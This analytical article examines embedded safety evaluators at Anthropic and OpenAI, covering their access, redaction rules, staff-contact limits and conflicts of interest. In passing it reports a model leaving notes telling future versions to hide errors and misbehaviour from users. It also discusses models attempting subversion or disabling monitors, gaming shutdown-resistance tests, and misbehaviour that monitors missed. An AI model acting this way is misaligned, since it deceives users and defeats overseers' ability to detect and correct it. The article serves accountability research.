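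McCandlish's argument is about public release, and others could check METR's work without that. A second evaluator could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and say whether it agrees. thezvi supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the evidence even if the public couldn't, though they would need expert help to interpret it. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. That may add useful detail, but it can't replace an outside check, because Anthropic would again decide what to include.

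### One risk report, two versions

METR's access had a clearer benefit in a second document it published on November 5, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A risk report is Anthropic's published assessment of the dangers its models pose. METR could read both the public and private versions of the August report.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and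 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the company's uncertainty. A reader would probably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below that level. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only someone who had read both versions could have concluded this, and testing the models would not have revealed the difference.

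METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. McCandlish said that Anthropic's forthcoming report would explain the company's position in relation to that policy.

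The two factors of two in this dispute measure different things. METR's compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace in an earlier period. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the risk report's factor as a comparison between Anthropic's research and the same research done without AI. As a rough calculation, suppose the earlier pace was 1, the October pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without the additional AI help, the pace would be 1.2, so that help would be making the research about 1.67 times as fast (2 / 1.2). AI's full effect would be larger, because researchers already had some help from it in the earlier period. METR's headline figure therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, and readers would need more of the redacted evidence to work that out.

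METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could automate it completely. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. By November, it had spent 11 weeks examining the possibility of such a speed-up.

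### Amodei's pledge and the three tiers

The embedded programme has a different origin. On September 12, a month after METR had begun its assessment, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the October programme as a result of that commitment. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them "share evidence and reasoned conclusions". The November assessment only half met that aim, because the public got METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them.

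Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to a Reuters report, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact | None |
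| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report's chapter. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's Faculty and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

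The six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of a model's neural network). The first two exclusions are ordinary protections for customers and for the company's dealings with its lawyers. The third could matter for safety. If a design change made a model's reasoning harder to follow, an evaluator who can't see the design might have to infer this from the model's behaviour or hear it from staff.

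Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. These terms are a large improvement on those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI had to approve the whole text.

It is less certain that the new terms would have let readers see the evidence missing from the November report. An early version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact. Estimates of algorithmic progress don't fit any of these examples. But Anthropic's October post also describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and much of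 the redacted evidence was of that kind. If the "narrowly defined" material that Anthropic may redact includes such information, METR could complain more openly next time and still be unable to show readers what it saw.

### METR's terms and the negotiations over publication

Anthropic's announcement followed the negotiations over editorial control that Reuters had reported earlier that week. By October 15, a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that the talks had evolved and that Anthropic had become more open. The press attention may have helped, but Reuters' account doesn't show why Anthropic changed its position.

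On October 14, the day before the announcement, METR published its own terms for this work. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

The first of these would help with the fear that may have followed the dismissals at OpenAI, since employees can speak more freely without a manager in the room. Anthropic's encouragement to its staff also helps, although an employee might still be unsure which answers would count as leaks.

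METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after the work ended, while the summary of the monitoring exercise at OpenAI took much longer to appear. The speed matters because a warning about a company's current models loses value quickly if the company trains a new one every month or two, as Anthropic did between July and October.

METR applied its rule on redactions in both of its November documents. Each opens by stating that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also states that it has described, in some form, every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Some of the redactions at Anthropic were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hid, so some descriptions may not be informative.

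A right to object helps only if the evaluator is willing to use it. METR says that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised them in November, at the top of its report, while six of its staff had desks at Anthropic. Smaller evaluators may find it harder to criticise a developer. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish at all, and Anthropic will decide whether SecureBio moves to a tier with more freedom.

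### Can six people do the work?

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from the security industry. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the programme but objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but he says nobody should treat the rest as checked.

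METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or around 28 person-weeks, to investigate a single question. As a rough estimate, six people working full-time for 46 weeks a year could complete about ten such investigations, if Anthropic's own staff continued to give as much help. That would fall far short of an audit of everything the company does, and Krell is right that readers should not mistake it for one.

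But six people with good access can choose what to investigate, and that may matter more than how many there are. It took METR one careful reading of two versions of a risk report to discover that the public had received the more reassuring one. To choose well, evaluators have to know where a company's account of itself is likely to be weakest. METR's staff can learn that more easily by spending several months among Anthropic's risk assessors than from a list of documents the company has selected for them.

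## OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, a month after METR's staff moved into Anthropic, OpenAI announced that four organisations would send "embedded assessors" to work inside OpenAI. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested OpenAI's models before. The other two were Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that makes software for interpreting what happens inside a model.

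OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than the programme delivered. On September 12 he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi points out that OpenAI's November announcement left this promise out. OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House accord that its executives signed later in September, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The accord is easier to meet, because OpenAI describes it as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls, and such assessments could take many forms.

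### What the four are examining

OpenAI had explained in September what it wanted outsiders to assess. It defined a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument from such claims that the company is managing a risk adequately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts of a safety case, depending on their expertise. The November programme follows this plan.

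| Assessor | Question | Material | Time and staff | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What does a model's internal activity reveal about problems in training? | Internal models and systems, studied with Goodfire's own software | Not reported | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
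| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its monitors missed? | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not reported | The public, after any redactions |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | Six weeks from early December | The public, in one report, and a board committee, which gets the full text |

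Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during this stage. An assessor who can query several checkpoints can see roughly when a behavior appeared.

Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. According to thezvi, Apollo will test four claims about subversion, which means a model undermining the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has already found behaviour close to subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began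 leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

To investigate such cases, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, along with records of reinforcement learning runs that show the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo can also query checkpoints. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no access to training data.

METR is studying one training run, within which it may set its own priorities and choose its searches and experiments. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to retest OpenAI's monitoring system, in which it found several vulnerabilities over the summer. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

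Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, so it doesn't count as a fourth independent check on OpenAI's claims. OpenAI says the main objective is to monitor and debug training runs, primarily for its own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes it because OpenAI gets more help understanding its models.

### The terms for assessors

The rules differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail, and Apollo has disclosed much of its own.

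**Scope.** OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims and to particular models and periods. It may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

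Both teams work on OpenAI's equipment. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides temporary workspace. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on the models and read their raw reasoning. The models include at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security problems and confidentiality problems. This protects OpenAI from an assessor with ties to a rival. Readers are more worried about ties to OpenAI itself, and screening by OpenAI does little about those. Goodfire is an example, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. thezvi relays that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That reflects well on its motives, but Goodfire could receive another offer, and its owners might not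 want to offend the bidder.

Individual assessors can have a similar conflict if they hope to work for OpenAI one day. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a minimum wait between assessing a company and joining it or one of its rivals. Transluce's published terms do not include one. A one-year wait, for example, would make it harder for an assessor to negotiate a job while writing the report, and OpenAI's secrets would have time to become outdated before the assessor could take them to a competitor. But small nonprofits might struggle to recruit people who would have to wait before joining a leading laboratory.

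**Disputes.** If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it first approaches its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go straight to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the organisation under assessment, and nobody outside OpenAI can overrule a refusal.

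**Publication.** Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mostly with an unreleased model. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models and badly on the internal one, its public report can include only the first finding, though the Safety and Security Committee would see both.

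Apollo also has the right to explain its working conditions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". The paper describes OpenAI's agreement to this as essential to the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects what readers can judge for themselves, and will list the questions it couldn't assess.

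### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo has stricter rules for what people tell it than for what it finds in the records. Suppose an engineer knows that an internal model tried to disable a monitor, and wants to tell one of Apollo's six assessors.

What happens next depends on whether the engineer is on OpenAI's list of authorised staff. OpenAI chooses who is on it, although Apollo can suggest names. An authorised engineer can discuss the incident, and the two sides must keep a record of any formal conversation, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports. If an engineer who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI would therefore learn that the engineer wanted to talk before Apollo learned why. Few engineers would do this lightly six weeks after OpenAI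 had dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contacts with outsiders.

Even if Apollo hears the story, it can't publish it on the engineer's word alone. It must either find independent proof, for instance in the monitoring records, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report the incident.

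These rules restrict Apollo more together than separately. If the model that attacked the monitor is one Apollo has agreed to study, Apollo can probably check the employee's tip without OpenAI's help. If it is another model, or the incident happened outside the agreed period, Apollo may have no right to the records needed to prove it, and publication then depends on OpenAI's attestation. The tip would be most valuable in this case, because Apollo would never have found the incident on its own.

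Apollo could still use the tip to request wider access, or to design a test of whether the models it is studying do the same thing. But the most a reader could learn about the incident itself is that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement relevant to Apollo's third claim. The reader couldn't tell whether OpenAI declined because the engineer was wrong, because confirming the statement would reveal a secret, or because the truth was embarrassing, though Apollo would have some idea.

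It makes sense to require some confirmation, because employees misremember, pass on rumours and describe other teams' work inaccurately, and an assessor who is new to the company may not know enough to notice. An attestation also commits the company in a way that a private remark does not, so a false one would harm it if it came to light. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm a statement without giving a reason that readers can assess. The rule would be fairer if OpenAI had to answer by a fixed date and say whether it was declining because the statement was false or because it was confidential. Readers would then know whether there was something to confirm.

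### How far the terms fall short of Altman's pledge

"Employee-like access" has no agreed meaning, and no employee of a large company can see everything. METR offered a reasonable definition in October, writing that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Apollo asks for more for a fully independent assessment. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo wants an employee's access to all useful data, logs and documents, on terms that would work even if the developer were trying to hide unfavourable information.

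The November terms fall short of both. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's announcement offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor who noticed something odd in a neighbouring project would have to check whether the project was in scope and whether the person they wanted to ask was on the list, while an OpenAI researcher could message a colleague about it the same afternoon.

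Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four really seem able to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Von Arx added, referring to the messaging service OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. Slack access may be the most important permission the assessors lack. Staff often mention a problem to one another long before anybody writes a report about it, and an assessor who could search those messages would learn of it without anyone having to risk speaking up. OpenAI could reasonably exclude some channels, such as those about customers or legal advice, and open the rest.

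Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, argued that the programme contradicts Altman's pledge because it treats auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks. This comes from Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source, but thezvi also says that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, and Mother Jones, which made similar criticisms, discloses that its parent organisation has sued the company. But Transluce and OpenAI have both published terms that support the critics' central point.

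OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

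The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. The industry has no settled standard for embedding, but OpenAI had several proposals to draw on. METR had published its terms in October, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic had given METR access on broader terms a month earlier. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI might begin cautiously, but not why Altman promised a particular level of access in September.

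The promise to deepen access is more credible for Transluce than for the other assessors, because Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. They haven't settled the details.

### Apollo's complaint in December

The disagreement over scope became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

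Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He wrote that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. According to Infobae, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far by computing power, including its transcripts and monitors, that they had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

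Chen's account of the access is compatible with Meinke's, because reinforcement learning is one part of training and a single run produces one model or a few versions of it. They disagree about whether this access is a starting point or the limit. Apollo's assignment has two stages, and OpenAI may have meant the training run for the first stage only. But Apollo had agreed to test four claims, and only the first is mainly about training. To test whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need records of that use. Nightingale's researchers said in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

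Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Transluce has promised to list its requests and OpenAI's answers. If Apollo published such a list, readers could see whether OpenAI had refused its request for records of internal use, had not yet answered it, or had never received it.

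Apollo at least complained while there was still time to change the terms. An assessor who waits until the final report can only explain why the work failed. Chen's objection that talks were still open is understandable, since public pressure can sour a negotiation. By December 5, neither side had announced new terms or a date for the report.

### What a narrow assessment can settle

A narrow scope has advantages, because an assessor with a definite claim to test knows which evidence would count against it and can ask for exactly that evidence. To find out whether training rewarded concealment, for example, Apollo could collect cases where a model hid an error and compare their rewards with those it got for admitting one. If hiding errors consistently earned more, Apollo would have strong evidence against OpenAI's claim about training. An evaluator with general access to the building but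 no reward records could spend four months there without getting evidence that strong.

It is much harder to confirm a claim that something never happened. One proven attempt at subversion during internal use would refute Apollo's third claim, but no sample of transcripts can establish it. Suppose METR reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random from the training run and finds no sabotage. If a share r of all the transcripts contained sabotage that METR would recognise, the chance of finding none would be

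(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰.

If one transcript in 1,000 contained such sabotage, the chance of METR's sample containing none would be about 5%. Finding none would therefore let METR say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 1,000. If the run had produced ten million transcripts (an invented figure), as many as 10,000 could still contain sabotage. Targeted searches would help METR find rare cases, but only of kinds it had thought to look for. The result would also apply only to that run.

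Problems can also start in parts of the process that an assessor isn't allowed to see. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. The model may be safe, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that test. Steidley argued that an outsider needs an employee's access to tell which. Apollo could miss such training if it took place before the stage Apollo is allowed to examine.

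OpenAI wrote in September that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". That is difficult when OpenAI chooses the claims, the models and the people, because its choices reflect the risks it already has in mind. In the same document, OpenAI also asked whether its staff had followed the conditions in a safety case, but none of the four assignments announced in November centres on that question. To answer it, an assessor would need to compare the written conditions with what staff did day to day, by reading their messages and interviewing staff OpenAI had not selected.

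## Accenture at Anthropic: who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic, like OpenAI, chose its own assessors. On September 18, 2026, it named Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, as its first embedded evaluator, four weeks before it announced METR's access. Accenture already sold services built on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic would pay it directly for the evaluation.

### The task and the money

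Faculty, which Accenture bought earlier in 2026, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Because Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI, Anthropic expects it to bring knowledge of how businesses use AI.

The announcement also said that embedded evaluators in general would observe models during training, follow release decisions, speak to employees and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Accenture apparently did not have that much access a month later. According to CNA, Anthropic said on October 15 that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that newer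 evaluators start with less while Anthropic makes sure they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". They have not said how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture. If Anthropic paid Accenture $1 billion in equal yearly amounts, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

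Anthropic describes the direct payment as temporary. It wants governments or a pooled fund to pay evaluators in the long term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The deal is non-exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators. Anthropic expects leading developers to use several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

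### A business partner since 2025

In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude (Anthropic, 2025). About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* (Szkutak, 2025) reports that Accenture confirmed the deal would last three years but declined to discuss the financial terms. The partnership should overlap with roughly the first two years of the evaluation work. Accenture also sells Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic.

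Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a commercial interest in customers' confidence in AI generally.

### Does Accenture meet Anthropic's own criteria?

In October Anthropic set out four things it looks for in an arrangement with evaluators: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. To be independent, it says, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally.

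Accenture can meet the equity condition by declaring that it owns no shares in Anthropic. It is harder to judge whether Accenture meets the financial condition. Clubic points out the tension between requiring financial independence and paying Accenture directly. Accenture as a whole could easily survive without Anthropic's fees, but the people who write the findings work for Faculty, a much smaller business. If Anthropic became one of Faculty's largest clients, Faculty's managers would have good reason to worry about losing the contract.

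Accenture's operations also depend at least partly on Anthropic, because it has trained staff and built products around Claude. It could move some of that work to OpenAI's models, but switching would take money and effort.

The sales partnership is a more serious conflict of interest than the fee. Suppose Faculty finds that Claude's safeguards fail when a company connects Claude to its internal databases. Publishing the finding could reduce Accenture's sales of Claude projects, so Accenture has a reason to soften it even if nobody at Anthropic objects. Paying for the evaluation from a government fund would not remove this incentive.

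However, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that AI models going rogue are a business risk for the companies that make them. Accenture would also suffer if a model it had recommended harmed its clients. But a lost sale hurts immediately, while the damage from an overlooked flaw may never come or may be hard to trace to the evaluator. Accenture's interest in its reputation will therefore protect the public best against flaws that clients would soon notice themselves.

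Accenture's position was weaker than METR's in October on the other two criteria, access and publication. Anthropic may improve that position, but until it does, Accenture is an embedded evaluator mainly in name.

### The open letter on independence

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, at a minimum, the letter says leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator also "should not have other significant commercial business with them" or accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

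Accenture meets the first condition but appears to fail the second, because a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff are hard to call insignificant. The third condition forbids only payment that depends on the findings, so it allows a fixed fee from Anthropic. The prospect of renewal is a borderline case, because even if a contract promises the same fee for any result, the developer can decline to sign another one after a harsh report.

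The letter is stricter than Anthropic about what other business an evaluator can do with the developer. Under Anthropic's wording, a large firm could do a great deal of other work for Anthropic as long as the firm didn't depend on that work. The Straits Times carries no reply from either company to the letter.

### Who could put pressure on an evaluator?

Changing who pays the evaluator changes who can influence it.

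| Source of money | Who could apply pressure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer | Ending the contract, or offering and withholding other work |
| Free computing credits | The developer | Cutting or delaying the credits |
| Donations | Donors | Declining to give again, or favouring evaluators who share their views |
| Levy or pooled fund | The companies together, and whoever runs the fund | Lobbying for a smaller levy or friendlier managers, or leaving if the fund is voluntary |
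| Public money | Ministers, officials and legislators | Cutting the budget or ordering the evaluator to stop publishing |

A developer can reduce the pressure on an evaluator by paying several years in advance and giving up the right to end the contract over a finding. The evaluator would then feel the pressure mainly near the end of the term. Nothing published about the Accenture deal shows whether it includes these protections.

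Losing free credits would hurt METR, which used many of them in the Hugging Face investigation alone. But an evaluator with enough money could buy as much usage of any public model.

With roughly $71 million in donation commitments, METR has shown that an evaluator can grow without charging developers, but critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Critics also object that METR comes from the same AI safety movement as many people at Anthropic. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That rule excludes the most obvious conflict of interest but, as worded, does not cover investors or more junior employees.

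Donors' influence could also work against developers. Donors who give because they think AI is very dangerous might prefer evaluators who report alarming results. Publishing a list of large donors and their holdings in AI companies would help readers judge both possibilities.

A levy paid into a pooled fund separates payment from the choice of evaluator. If six companies each paid a sixth of the cost, one company unhappy with a finding could withdraw at most a sixth of the money, and a legal duty to pay would prevent even that. The fund would offer less protection if all six disliked the same finding, for example that a training method they all used taught models to hide mistakes. They could then lobby together to replace the fund's managers or shrink the fund.

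Public money lets a government evaluator pay its staff without having to please developers, but the evaluator answers to politicians. CAISI, for example, was reportedly ordered to pause its public reports. A government may also be a large customer of the company being evaluated, or may want its national champions to look safe.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June 2026, recommended government or pooled funding for evaluators. It would require evaluators to have no financial interests in the developer, to disclose their funding, equity, board seats and employment ties, and perhaps to observe a cooling-off period. Three months later Anthropic hired Accenture, a business partner. This isn't quite a broken promise, because the framework is a proposal for legislation and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature supply of independent evaluators does not yet exist.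 But the arrangement is far from what Anthropic thinks the law should require.

### Dependence on future access

An evaluator that takes no money from anyone with an interest in AI would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. It can buy credits to use public models, but it can't buy access that the developer refuses to sell. The developer also loses very little by refusing, while the evaluator may lose access to what it studies.

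METR has admitted yielding on some redactions, but it is in a relatively strong position because it works with several developers and could continue without one of them. An evaluator that works with a single developer has no other to turn to. Even METR has to consider that a harsh report about Anthropic or OpenAI may discourage other companies from inviting it in.

Anthropic's tiers add an incentive to reach mild conclusions, because evaluators on the lower tiers hope to move up and Anthropic decides who does. It is reasonable for Anthropic to be cautious at first with organisations that have never held its secrets. But an evaluator can't know whether it will be promoted for handling secrets carefully or for reaching mild conclusions, so it may try to do both. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing the conditions for each tier in advance and giving reasons when it turns an evaluator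 down.

Experts have raised a related concern, CNA reports, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. This can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest and nobody fears losing access. Suppose experts disagree about a problem, so that each of five evaluators has an independent 60% chance of judging it serious. If the company has to accept an evaluator picked at random, the public has a 60% chance of hearing a warning. If the company can find out the evaluators' views beforehand, it can avoid a warning unless all five are worried, and the chance of that is

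0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08.

In practice, evaluators read the same research and tend to agree more than this, so the true effect would be smaller. Anthropic calls the practice "evaluator shopping" in its June framework. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

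There is no evidence that Anthropic chose Accenture to get an easy verdict. It also chose METR, which later publicly criticised Anthropic's redactions. But under the same arrangement, another developer could choose a worse evaluator and describe it in the same terms.

### Company-paid auditors under a public board

Financial auditing is the obvious precedent for letting companies pay their evaluators. A listed company in the United States hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts. After Enron collapsed, whose auditor Arthur Andersen had also sold it consulting services, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

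So letting a company pay its own auditor can be tolerable if someone else punishes bad audits. Nobody has that power over Anthropic's evaluators. A rule like the one on consulting would probably also force Accenture to choose between evaluating Claude and selling projects built on it.

The comparison fails in other ways too. Accountants work to detailed standards, whereas Anthropic says there are none yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. An inspector reviewing an AI evaluation would therefore often have no agreed procedure to compare it with. Accountants can also check a company's records with outsiders, for example by asking its bank to confirm a balance. No outsider has records that could confirm most of what a developer says about training or internal incidents. A listed company can replace its auditor but must have one, while a developer that volunteers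 for evaluation can stop.

### Examiners inside banks

According to Clubic, Anthropic prefers a comparison with banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangers to the public early.

The comparison with bank examiners works well for access, since both kinds of examiner learn things from daily contact that they wouldn't find in a finished report. But Anthropic's evaluators have less power. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, chooses its own examiners and pays them from fees it charges banks. Its examiners can demand records, and the office can order a bank to change its conduct. Anthropic picked its evaluators and decided what they may see, and it doesn't have to follow their advice.

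Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank examiners is unfavorable to Anthropic. Large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Rotation matters because examiners who spend years beside the same colleagues may come to share their assumptions. Embedded AI evaluators face the same risk, and so few people are qualified that rotating them would be hard.

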